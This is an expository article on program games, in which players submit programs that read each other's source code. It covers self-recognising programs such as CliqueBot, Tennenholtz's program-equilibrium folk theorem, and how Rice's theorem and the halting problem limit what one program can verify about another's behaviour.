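# What programs can verify about each other in program games: program equivalence, undecidability and equilibrium

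## Games in which players submit programs

A program game is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs as input and outputs an action, and these actions determine the players' payoffs. A player can therefore submit a conditional strategy, such as "cooperate if the other program will cooperate". Such a strategy requires predicting what the other program will do, and the theory of computation limits how well any method can do this.

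*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) credits McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 with the first programs that cooperate with each other in this way. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the setting the form that most later work uses. The wider field is now called open-source game theory, a term from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). In that paper, a "program" can be a company's bylaws as well as software, if other parties can read it.

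### From choosing actions to submitting programs

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), once, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player can see what the other is doing. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Defection is better in both cases, so it dominates cooperation, and two players who reason this way get 0 each when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Other authors use different numbers (Oesterheld adds 1 to every entry), but the dominance argument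 depends only on their ranking.

For defection to be dominant, the other player's action must also stay the same whichever action one picks. Levine (2026) includes this condition in *Math for AI Safety*, stating that defection is dominant when the players are opaque to each other. In a program game, the players are no longer opaque to each other.

Write p(q) for the action that program p outputs when its input is the text of program q. The outcome function of a two-player program game is then

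outcome(p, q) = (p(q), q(p)).

Each program runs once, with the other's text as its input, and does not receive the other's output. The simplest example uses two programs that ignore their input. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D, so outcome(CooperateBot, DefectBot) is (C, D), and the players who submitted them get −1 and 3. In Tennenholtz's version, programs may also output a probability for each action, in which case the payoffs are expected values.

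Because every pair of programs has a payoff, the program game is itself an ordinary game whose strategies are programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise becomes a program equilibrium when each player submits the program that always plays their equilibrium action. These programs ignore their input, so a player who switches programs changes only their own action, which cannot raise their payoff. A pair of CooperateBots is not an equilibrium, because either player could submit DefectBot instead and earn 3.

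DefectBot, however, no longer dominates. CliqueBot cooperates exactly when the opponent's text is identical to its own, so against CliqueBot, DefectBot earns 0 and a second CliqueBot earns 2. Defection dominates in the original game because it earns more against each fixed action of the opponent. In a program game, only the opponent's program is fixed, and its action can change with the text it receives.

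All of this rests on the strong assumptions that each program receives the other's true text and that players cannot override the actions their own programs output. Duclaux and colleagues therefore describe the programs as mutually transparent commitment devices. Tennenholtz imagines a shared computer that runs both programs to determine the actions, which the players then carry out simultaneously, as in any one-shot game.

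### How a program can refer to its own text

CliqueBot's rule mentions CliqueBot's own text. So does "cooperate if the opponent cooperates with me", since what the opponent does depends on the text it receives. At first sight this looks impossible, because a program that contained a complete quotation of itself would have to be longer than itself. Programmers get round the difficulty with a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives one in two lines of Python:

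```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the two lines above. The symbols `\n` and `%%` stand for a line break and a single percent sign. Instead of printing the text, the program could store it in a variable and compare it with something else, as long as the template also includes the lines that do this.

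Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalizes the trick. For any program M that takes a program text and an input x, there is a program Q that takes only x and, for every x, does exactly what M does when given Q's own text and x. The Waterloo notes build Q by joining three pieces. The first writes down a stored description of the other two. The second uses that description to reconstruct the first and attaches it, so that the complete text of Q precedes x. The third is M, which then runs on Q's text and x.

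CliqueBot follows directly from the theorem. Let M compare its two inputs and output C if they are identical and D if they are not; the corresponding Q is CliqueBot. The University of South Carolina's *self reference* uses the same construction outside game theory, in a textbook example of a machine that accepts its own description and rejects everything else. By 1988, Howard had written such a program in BASIC, which printed "Same Program" when its input was a copy of itself.

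Most authors skip the construction and let programs refer to their own text. Tennenholtz's small language provides the keyword MY PROGRAM for this. Oesterheld assumes that programs have direct access to their own text, and notes that quines would give all the same results without that assumption. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use "quining" as an informal name for Kleene's theorem and for its counterpart in formal logic.

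### Same text, same behaviour, cooperation in this match

"I will cooperate if the other program is like mine" and "I will cooperate if the other program will" sound close to each other, but they call for different checks. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, separate three conditions that a program could put in front of "cooperate, else defect". With run(p, x) for the result of program p on input x, the conditions are:

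```
same text:                    their_text == my_text
same behaviour:               for every x:
                                  run(their_text, x) == run(my_text, x)
cooperation in this match:    run(their_text, my_text) == C
```

The middle condition, behavioural equivalence, holds when, on every input, two programs either give the same result or both fail to halt. Programs with the same text are always behaviourally equivalent, because the text and the input together determine what a deterministic program does. In Tennenholtz's language, this is true only if the input includes the number of the player who submitted the program. The language has a keyword for that number, MY INDEX, so the same text can play one action for player 1 and another for player 2.

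Programs that behave identically can have different source code. Howard noted that adding a few spaces changes a program's text but, in most languages, not its behaviour. In Levine's example, CliqueBot therefore defects against a functionally identical agent whose code is formatted differently.

Cooperation in a match does not require equivalence at all. Consider CooperateBot and a program, here named WaryBot, that makes one exception:

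```
def CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

def WaryBot(opponent):
    if opponent == text_of_DefectBot:
        return D
    return C
```

When these two meet, both output C and each player earns 2. Yet they are not behaviourally equivalent, because one outputs C and the other D when given DefectBot's text. Equivalence also does not guarantee cooperation. Two DefectBots have identical text and give the same output on every input, but they defect against each other. Two CliqueBots cooperate because their rule is to cooperate when the other program's text matches their own, and a program with the opposite rule would defect against its copies.

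For most conditional strategies, the third condition is the one that matters. A player's payoff depends only on the two actions in outcome(p, q). To avoid the −1 that comes from cooperating with a defector, a player needs to know only the opponent's action on this particular text, not its behavior on the infinitely many other inputs. Some strategies require slightly more. PrudentBot, designed by Barasz and colleagues, also checks whether its opponent defects against DefectBot, so that it can defect against programs that cooperate with everyone and get 3 instead of 2. It still checks the opponent's behavior on only two inputs, which is far less than checking full equivalence.

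The third condition can be circular, because the opponent's action may depend on what it determines about the checking program, whose own action depends on the opponent's. Van der Hoek and colleagues show this dependence in their pseudocode by passing the checking program to the opponent as an argument. If each program checks the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

### Decidable, semi-decidable and undecidable questions

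In computability theory, a yes-or-no question covers a whole family of cases, such as "does program p output C on input x?" for every possible p and x. A question is decidable if a single algorithm always halts with the right answer for every case, and undecidable if no algorithm does. Whether two texts are identical is decidable, because an algorithm can compare them character by character until it finds a difference or reaches the end.

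Some undecidable questions are semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every yes but may run forever on a no. One example is whether program p outputs C on input x. An algorithm can run p on x, and if the answer is yes, C eventually appears. But if p is still running after a billion steps, it might output C later or never.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm does this correctly in every case. Halting is semi-decidable, because one can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting. Running forever is not even semi-decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the reason, a result that Post published in 1944. If one procedure confirmed every case of halting and another confirmed every case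 of running forever, one could decide the halting problem by alternating steps of the two until one of them answered.

Behavioural equivalence is undecidable too in a general-purpose language, as van der Hoek and colleagues observe.

The undecidability theorems rule out a single method that is right about every opponent, but they allow methods that are right about many opponents and give up on the rest. For example, anyone who reads CooperateBot can tell that it halts and what it outputs, and a program can establish this mechanically.

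### Programs that never output an action

A program that runs forever leaves the outcome of the game undefined, so the definition of a program game has to address such programs. The simplest way is to exclude them. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it halts, and one can verify that a program outputs an action by checking that each branch ends in one. For richer languages, he admits only always-halting programs, which output an action on every input, whatever the other players submit.

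If programs are written in a general-purpose language, no referee could correctly screen all entries for that requirement by inspecting them, because whether a program halts on every input is undecidable. Duclaux and colleagues require only that every admissible program halt when it receives the text of any admissible program. This condition is weaker, since a program may loop on texts that nobody can submit. They assume the condition holds and do not propose a test for it.

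A second approach is to admit faulty programs and punish the players who submit them. In a footnote, Tennenholtz gives a player who submits an invalid program a payoff worse than any in the original game, and gives the other players a payoff better than any in it. No player then has a reason to submit an invalid program. The referee's difficulty remains, because somebody still has to recognise the invalid programs.

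Oesterheld allows a milder rule, under which a program that never halts counts as having played a default action, such as D. Every pair of programs then has a well-defined payoff, but no algorithm can compute it in every case, because a referee would have to establish that a program will never halt before assigning it the default. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, instead leave the payoff undefined when programs do not halt against each other. They look for a player's best response only among programs that halt against the others, and for more general programs they add restrictions against deliberately failing to halt.

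The choice of default action can change which profiles are equilibria. Suppose both players submit a program that runs its opponent with its own text as input and copies the resulting action. The two programs run forever. If the default is D, both count as defecting and earn 0. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to CooperateBot, which the remaining copier would match, and both would earn 2. If the default is C, the two copiers earn 2 each. They form a program equilibrium, because a copier's action always equals its opponent's and so no other program can earn more against it. Under the rule of Cooper and colleagues, the pair has no payoff.

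## Comparing program texts

A program can check another program most directly by comparing the other program's text with its own. This is enough for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a slightly longer program extends the method to other games and any number of players.

### Two CliqueBots in equilibrium

Here is CliqueBot in full, with `my_text` standing for the program's own text:

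```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_text:
        return C
    return D
```

When both players submit CliqueBot, each program receives a text identical to its own and outputs C, so each player earns 2. If player 1 instead submits some other program q, player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and outputs D. Player 1 then gets 0 if q outputs D and −1 if q outputs C, both of which are worse than 2. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

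The argument covers every possible q, whatever q does. CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own and doesn't predict the opponent's behavior. The comparison takes about as many steps as the shorter text has characters. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects on it, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back.

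To compare this equilibrium with the one between two DefectBots, it helps to set out what the row player earns in each match:

| | vs CooperateBot | vs DefectBot | vs CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama uses a table of this kind to show that only CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable. In a population of DefectBots, a few CliqueBots do as well as everyone else against DefectBots and better against each other, so they can spread. A few DefectBots in a population of CliqueBots earn 0, while the CliqueBots earn 2.

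### McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein

McAfee's 1984 program appeared in an unpublished article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard (1988) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and learned of McAfee's article only when his own was about to be printed. He called the strategy MIRROR.

Howard wanted to make sense of a 1966 argument by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, because the other will then cooperate too. Howard replaced the assumption that the players know each other to be rational with the assumption that they know each other's algorithms. He credits the underlying idea to Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads.

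Howard imagines a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. His payoffs are 1 higher than the standard ones for mutual defection and for being defected on, and otherwise the same. With five DefectBots and five MIRROR programs, each DefectBot finishes with 9 points and each MIRROR program with 13. Howard claims that if everybody in a population uses the self-recognising program, a small group of invaders does badly and dies out. He does not define an equilibrium between programs.

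Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, came closer to the modern definition. In Section 10.4, he treats the choice of a machine as a move in a separate game, the "machine game", and observes that two self-recognising machines are an equilibrium of it. He then extends the point to any two-player game. He calls an outcome enforceable if each player has an action that would leave the other no better off than in that outcome, whatever the other did. Every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game, though Rubinstein leaves the construction as an exercise.

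A version of the main theorem for two players and unrandomised actions was therefore in print six years before *Program Equilibrium*. Tennenholtz extended it to any number of players and to randomised strategies, wrote out the program, and named the equilibrium.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A folk theorem is a result that every feasible payoff profile can be reached in some equilibrium, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others can hold them to. The best-known folk theorems concern repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but the programs read each other before acting, so they can punish a deviation in that same round.

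What the others can hold player i to is the minimax value

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, sᵢ is player i's strategy, and s₋ᵢ lists the strategies of all the others, who may randomise independently of one another. In words, the others choose the strategies that are worst for player i, given that player i will reply as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the worst that the opponent can do is defect, the best reply is to defect too, and so v₁ = v₂ = 0.

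By Tennenholtz's theorem, a payoff profile arises in some program equilibrium exactly when independently randomised strategies can produce it and it gives every player i at least vᵢ.

To reach such a profile, all players submit the same program. It stores the agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator i, the strategy that each other player j uses to hold i to vᵢ. In simplified form:

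```
def AgreedProgram(texts, my_index):
    for i in all players except my_index:
        if texts[i] != my_text:
            return punish[i][my_index]
    return agreed[my_index]
```

If everyone submits this program, every comparison succeeds and everyone plays the agreed strategy. If only player i submits something else, every other player's program finds the mismatch at position i and plays its part in the punishment. Player i then earns at most vᵢ, which is no more than the agreed payoff, so player i gains nothing by deviating.

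Tennenholtz's printed proof stops there, but the theorem also claims that no other payoffs are possible. Suppose player i gets less than vᵢ in some pair of programs. In a two-player game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, player i has a strategy that earns at least vᵢ against anything, so it gains by submitting a program that always plays that strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program is DefectBot. With more players, there may be no such strategy. But programs in Tennenholtz's small language can only test whether the submitted texts are equal. If player i's text differs from all the others, the other programs therefore respond the same way whatever action it plays, and its best reply to them earns at least vᵢ.

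Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma make an unequal agreement, in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability ½. Player 1 expects ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5, and player 2 expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. The agreement is an equilibrium if both players use the program "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise play your part", because a player who switched to any other program would face defection and earn at most 0. Player 1 gets the worse deal but still has no reason to switch. The agreement stops being an equilibrium only when player 2's probability of cooperating falls below ⅓. At ¼, for instance, player 1 would expect −0.25 and would do better with DefectBot.

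With three or more players, the punishers also have to agree on whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give 3 to everybody or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can leave things as they are, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or do the reverse. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 takes the 8, it gets 11 when nobody reacts and 8 when only one of the others punishes it. It gets less than 6 only if both punish it, with player 1 taking 3 from it and player 3 withholding its gift, which leaves it with 5. Both punishers must therefore identify player 2 as the culprit, which they can do immediately by comparing texts, since the culprit's text is the one that differs.

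Requiring players to randomise independently does not reduce the payoffs they can achieve in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does in other games. In Battle of the Sexes, two players get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. A shared coin toss between the two good outcomes would give each player 1.5 on average. Players who randomise separately sometimes choose differently, and no pair of separate strategies gives both of them 1.5. Tennenholtz notes that his result does not cover shared randomisation of this kind.

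### One renamed variable

These equilibria all exist despite undecidability, because a program can always decide whether two texts are identical and the proof doesn't require it to work out what a deviator's program would do. The limits of computation still matter because players may not submit exactly the same text.

Suppose that two people have the same plan, and one of them happens to call the input `rival`:

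```
def CliqueBot(rival):
    if rival == my_text:
        return C
    return D
```

When this program plays the original CliqueBot, each finds a difference in the first line and outputs D. Both players get 0, although both wanted to cooperate with anyone using their strategy. The extra spaces that Howard described also split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against each other. If ten players submit five copies of each version and everyone plays everyone else once, each earns 8 at the standard payoffs, compared with 18 each if all ten copies were identical. Cooper and colleagues call equilibria of this sort "very brittle".

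One might say that the two versions do the same thing, but strictly speaking they aren't behaviourally equivalent. Given the text of the original, the original outputs C and the renamed version outputs D, because each compares its input with a different text. A program that really is equivalent to the original has to cooperate with the original's text:

```
def Follower(opponent):
    if opponent == text_of_original_CliqueBot:
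        return C
    return D
```

On every input, Follower gives the same output as the original CliqueBot. When the two meet, however, Follower cooperates and CliqueBot defects, because Follower's text differs from its own. Follower's player gets −1, less than the renamed version got. Nakayama calls such programs self-sacrificing and proves that one exists for every self-recognising program.

### Looser tests of similarity

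An obvious repair is for the program to strip comments and optional spaces from both texts before comparing them. This handles Howard's extra spaces but not `rival`. The stripping must leave quoted strings alone and, in a language such as Python, keep the indentation that determines which lines belong together.

The program can also rename all variables by order of appearance, so that `opponent` and `rival` both become `v1`. Cooperation remains safe because two texts that match after these changes contain the same instructions, so an opponent that passes the test will apply the same test and cooperate back. But the test still rejects an equivalent program if its author reverses the comparison ("if the texts differ, return D; otherwise return C"), adds a line that has no effect, or uses another programming language, a case that Levine mentions.

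Howard proposed a bolder repair: comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could otherwise differ completely, and could even keep records of past games, as long as the subroutine did not consult those records. The right subroutine is hard to identify, however, because a program could contain a perfect copy of the cooperative subroutine, discard its result and defect. Howard's test is therefore safe only if the format of the programs guarantees that the subroutine's output is the action played. In a general-purpose language without such a format, finding which part of a program determines its action again requires predicting the program's behaviour.

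Nakayama's papers treat all such repairs together. An early one, *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, starts from the complaint that self-recognising programs cannot cooperate with programs that differ even very slightly from them. It replaces identity with any decidable relation between texts. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program then cooperates exactly when the opponent's text stands in that relation to its own. Cooperation is mutual only if the relation sorts programs into separate families whose members all apply the same test.

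His main example is a family consisting of one ancestor program and every program that results from adding redundant instructions to it. Even with only two redundant instructions to choose from, the ancestor has 2ⁿ descendants with n additions, so the family is infinite. Membership is still decidable, and all members cooperate with each other.

No such family can contain every program that behaves like its members. By Rice's theorem, every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. Behaving exactly like a given program is such a property, but membership of the family is decidable, so the two cannot coincide. Since all members of a family behave alike, some program outside it must behave as they do. That program cooperates with the members, and they defect on it, as CliqueBot did with Follower. A more thorough normaliser enlarges the family but always leaves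 out some such program.

Programs from separate families also defect on each other. Nakayama shows that merging the families with the rule "cooperate with any program that recognises its own family" would again require deciding a behavioural property.

### Lists of approved programs

A program can instead carry a list of texts that it will cooperate with. The texts need not resemble each other, so the list can include programs that no normaliser could reduce to the same text, such as programs in different languages or with different strategies. Howard sketches an extreme case, two programs P and Q that recognise each other and cooperate, although neither recognises itself. P and Q can't each quote the other in full, but, as in a quine, they can store a shared template and rebuild both texts from it.

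Someone has to check each program before adding it to the list. Approval is also one-sided, so if P lists a program that does not list P, P may cooperate and get −1. A finite list covers only finitely many of the infinitely many texts that behave like any given entry, so adding one space to a listed program can be enough to stop it from matching.

If the list is part of the program's text, adding an entry changes that text, so copies with the old list no longer recognise the updated program. Keeping the list in a separate file that all the programs consult avoids this, but then everyone has to agree on the file and on who may edit it.

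### Agreeing on the text beforehand

All these methods require the players to coordinate before they submit their programs. Two CliqueBots are an equilibrium, but so are two copies of the version with `rival`, or of any other variant, and the game gives players no basis for choosing among them. Normalisation lets a program accept more variants, but the normaliser is part of the program, and players who choose different normalisers will usually fail each other's tests.

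Because the folk theorem allows many equilibria, players can also disagree about which text to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would prefer a text under which the other always cooperates and they themselves cooperate only half the time. If each submits the text that favours them, the texts differ, both programs carry out the punishment, and both players get 0.

Such a mismatch isn't an equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching to the other's text if the other didn't switch. But if both switch at the same time, they exchange texts and their programs defect on each other again.

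## Why no program can decide how every opponent will behave

Players who have not agreed on a program text beforehand could still cooperate if each program could determine what the other will do. Ideally, each program would use a checker, `cooperates(p, q)`, that halts on every pair of programs. It would return True if p outputs C when given the text of q, and False if p outputs D or runs forever.

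### The contrarian program

No such checker exists. Suppose that somebody had written one. Anyone could then build it into this program:

```
def Contrarian(opponent):
    if cooperates(my_text, opponent):
        return D
    return C
```

Contrarian passes its own text to the checker, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It defects if the checker returns True and cooperates if the checker returns False, so the checker is wrong either way. This happens in every match, even one against CooperateBot. The usual proof that halting is undecidable has the same form. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) describes that proof as using a program that halts exactly when the supposed decider outputs that it will not.

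Even if programs that fail to halt are banned, the checker is still wrong about Contrarian. The checker halts on every pair of texts, so Contrarian always halts too, and the ban does not exclude it. Running p on q's text gives the right answer for every always-halting program p, but this method does not always halt. If Contrarian uses it as the checker, the method runs Contrarian, which runs the method on Contrarian, and so on without end. A player whose own program must halt on every input therefore cannot rely on it.

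A small change to the construction turns it into a limit on strategies. Let F be any always-halting program, and let the other player submit this:

```
def OppositeBot(opponent):
    if run(text_of_F, my_text) == C:
        return D
    return C
```

F halts on every text, so OppositeBot does too. When the two meet, OppositeBot's action is the opposite of F's, so F either cooperates with a defector or defects against a cooperator. Therefore, no always-halting program cooperates with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it.

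F's player can still choose which of the two mistakes F makes. If F is unexploitable, it defects against OppositeBot, which then cooperates. At the standard payoffs, F's player gets 3 and the other player gets −1. So an always-halting program can avoid cooperating with defectors, but only if it sometimes defects against an opponent that cooperates.

### Rice's theorem

Few people would submit Contrarian in earnest, but many ordinary-looking programs are just as hard to predict, so excluding programs that contain the checker would not avoid the problem. The difficulty also extends to every question about behaviour.

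Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the general result for sets whose members a program can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the set the program lists has that property. Textbooks now usually state the theorem in terms of a program's outputs on its inputs. In the lecture notes *Rice's Theorem*, a set of programs "respects equivalence" if every program that behaves identically to a member is also a member. Membership of such a set is a behavioural property, and it is undecidable unless the set contains every program or none.

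The notes prove this by showing that a method for deciding the property would also decide the halting problem. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that LOOP lacks the property. (If LOOP has the property, the same argument applies to the property of lacking it, since a method that decides one decides the other.) Some program Y has the property. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, write the following program:

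```
def Delayed(z):
    run(p, x)
    return run(Y, z)
```

If p halts on x, Delayed always reaches its second line and behaves like Y, so it has the property. If p runs forever on x, Delayed never gets past its first line and behaves like LOOP, so it lacks the property. If a program could decide the property, we could run it on Delayed to find out whether p halts on x. The halting problem is undecidable, so the property is undecidable too.

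Rice's theorem applies to the property "cooperates with me", where "me" stands for some fixed program. The property is behavioural, because two behaviourally equivalent opponents give the same output on my text. It is also non-trivial, because CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it, so it is undecidable. Here Y can be CooperateBot, and Delayed becomes a program that runs some long calculation and cooperates if the calculation ever ends. Delayed does not read its opponent's text or consult a checker.

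"Is behaviourally equivalent to me" also meets the conditions, because any program has equivalents and non-equivalents. So does "outputs an action on every input".

Brossard gives a different proof, based on polynomial equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write two programs that try combinations of numbers one after another until they find a solution. If they find one, the first always cooperates and the second always defects. A correct checker must then return different answers about the two programs if the equation has a solution, and the same answer if it has none, because both programs then run forever and are equivalent. Comparing the answers would reveal whether the equation has a solution, but Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich had established by 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for every equation.

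Brossard presents the proof as free of self-reference, and neither of the two programs refers to itself. But the proof uses the theorem about equations, which relies on translating programs into equations and on the undecidability of halting, so it still depends on self-reference indirectly. The example is useful in a program game because a player who knows nothing about the opponent's methods can submit a program whose action depends on an equation that nobody knows how to solve.

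### Which answers an algorithm can confirm

"Halts and cooperates with me" is semi-decidable, because a program can confirm it by running the opponent. Running the opponent also reveals a defection, so this test can fail to give an answer only for opponents that might never halt, such as Delayed.

*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) describes the Rice-Shapiro theorem, which Rice conjectured and Shapiro confirmed in 1956. It shows that a behavioural property is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm it from a program's text, exactly when an algorithm could also confirm it without the text, by querying the program's outputs. Every confirmation therefore rests on finitely many outputs. PrudentBot looks for opponents that cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot, a condition that two outputs are enough to establish. No finite number of outputs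 establishes that a program cooperates with everybody, so no algorithm can confirm this property for every program that has it.

Behavioural equivalence is harder for the same reason. Consider first two always-halting programs. If they differ, an algorithm can prove it by running both on one text after another until they give different actions. If they are equivalent, this search never ends, and no cleverer method can replace it. The reason is a construction that Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) use, for a different purpose, in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*. They define a sequence that consists entirely of zeros if a certain computation never halts, and that switches to ones at step t if the computation halts at step t. As a player in a program game, it looks like this:

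```
def LateDefector(opponent):
    if p halts on x within len(opponent) steps:
        return D
    return C
```

LateDefector always outputs an action, because it runs p for only as many steps as the opponent's text has characters. If p never halts on x, LateDefector is equivalent to CooperateBot. If p halts after a million steps, LateDefector cooperates with every opponent whose text is shorter than a million characters and defects against all others. So a method that could confirm every case of equivalence between always-halting programs could also confirm every case in which p never halts on x. No such method exists, because non-halting is not even semi-decidable.

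In an actual match, by contrast, LateDefector's opponent can run it and see whether it cooperates. It is harder to answer questions about all of an always-halting program's possible matches. Rice also proved a version of his theorem about the set of all values that an always-halting program outputs. Applied to games, it implies that no algorithm can decide whether an always-halting program cooperates with at least one opponent.

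No algorithm can confirm every case of equivalence between arbitrary programs, and none can confirm every case of difference. Rice showed that the set of programs that list a given set is never semi-decidable. The programs that list the empty set are those that never output anything, so equivalence to LOOP is not semi-decidable. Difference is not semi-decidable either, because the version of Delayed that cooperates after its calculation differs from CooperateBot exactly when p runs forever on x.

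The lecture notes give an example that needs no computability theory. A program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1 and then answers yes. According to the notes, nobody knows whether it answers yes on every positive whole number. A player could submit a program that converts the opponent's text into a number, runs this loop and then cooperates. If every positive whole number stands for some text, this program is equivalent to CooperateBot exactly when the loop always reaches 1. Finding out what it does against CliqueBot only requires running the loop from a single starting number.

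The table lists the questions in this order, with "me" standing for a fixed program.

| Question about an opponent | Can an algorithm confirm every yes? | Can an algorithm confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Is its text identical to mine? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cooperate with me, if it always halts? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cooperate with me, if it may run forever? | Yes | No |
| Is it equivalent to me, if we both always halt? | No | Yes |
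| Is it equivalent to me, if either of us may run forever? | No | No |

### Every conditional program separates some equivalent opponents

Rice's theorem implies that if an always-halting program F treats all behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, it must either cooperate with every opponent or defect against every opponent. The set of opponents with which F cooperates is decidable, because one can run F on any opponent's text and look at the action. If F treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, then "F cooperates with it" is also a behavioural property of opponents. By Rice's theorem, a decidable behavioural property belongs to every program or to none.

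An always-halting program F that is not constant must therefore cooperate with one opponent and defect on another that behaves the same way. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) gives a version of Rice's theorem close to this wording, in which every decidable predicate that is extensional, meaning that it depends only on behaviour, is constant. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2017) states the theorem in terms of classes of programs that compute the same function. No collection of whole classes is decidable except the empty collection and the collection of all classes. The set of opponents with which F cooperates must therefore include some, but not all, of the programs in at least one class.

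CliqueBot and Follower have already illustrated this, since they are equivalent but CliqueBot cooperates with its own text and defects on Follower's. OppositeBot provides another example for any always-halting F that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects on DefectBot. OppositeBot ignores its opponent and always plays the opposite of F's action against OppositeBot. If F defects on OppositeBot, then OppositeBot always cooperates and is equivalent to CooperateBot, with which F cooperates. If F cooperates with OppositeBot, then OppositeBot always defects and is equivalent to DefectBot, on which F defects.

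The same trick works for other programs. If F cooperates with a program a and defects against a program b, we can write a program that behaves like b if F cooperates with it and like a if F defects against it. Either way, F treats the new program differently from an equivalent one. If a and b always halt, so does the new program, because F always halts. So if F distinguishes between any two always-halting opponents, it also distinguishes between two equivalent ones, even when the game admits only programs that always halt.

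How much this matters in practice depends on which equivalent programs F treats differently. CliqueBot cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against equivalent programs with different texts, but a program can do much better. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes programs that search for proofs and can cooperate with many opponents whose texts differ from theirs. By the argument above, these programs also defect against some programs equivalent to opponents they cooperate with, such as those whose cooperation takes too long to prove. Rice's theorem implies that such cases exist, but not how often they would come up.

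### What reading a program adds to running it

A program can be conditional and still treat equivalent opponents alike if its author gives up the requirement that it halt on every input. The following program runs its opponent against DefectBot and copies the result:

```
def Tester(opponent):
    return run(opponent, text_of_DefectBot)
```

Tester halts against every opponent that always halts, and it treats equivalent opponents alike because it uses only their behaviour. It runs forever when given the text of LOOP. When Tester plays against itself, each copy runs the other against DefectBot, and that simulated copy runs DefectBot against DefectBot, so both copies output D.

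Tester does not need its opponent's source code. It could do the same with a sealed machine that only accepted texts and returned actions. Even by reading the code, a program that halts against every always-halting opponent cannot base its decision on some broader feature of the opponent's behaviour, such as whether it cooperates with nearly everybody. This follows from a theorem that Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved in 1957. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) calls it one of the most important theorems in computable analysis, and notes that Ceitin proved it independently in 1962 in a more general setting.

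In a program game, the theorem applies to any program G that outputs C or D on the text of every always-halting opponent and treats equivalent ones alike. For every such opponent q, there is a finite list of texts such that G takes the same action against every always-halting opponent that responds to those texts as q does. When G is Tester, the list contains only the text of DefectBot. The list may differ between opponents, since a program could, for instance, defect at once on opponents that defect against CooperateBot and run further tests only on the others. Hoyrup and Rojas explain the theorem by saying that a machine with the text of p "cannot do better than just running p".

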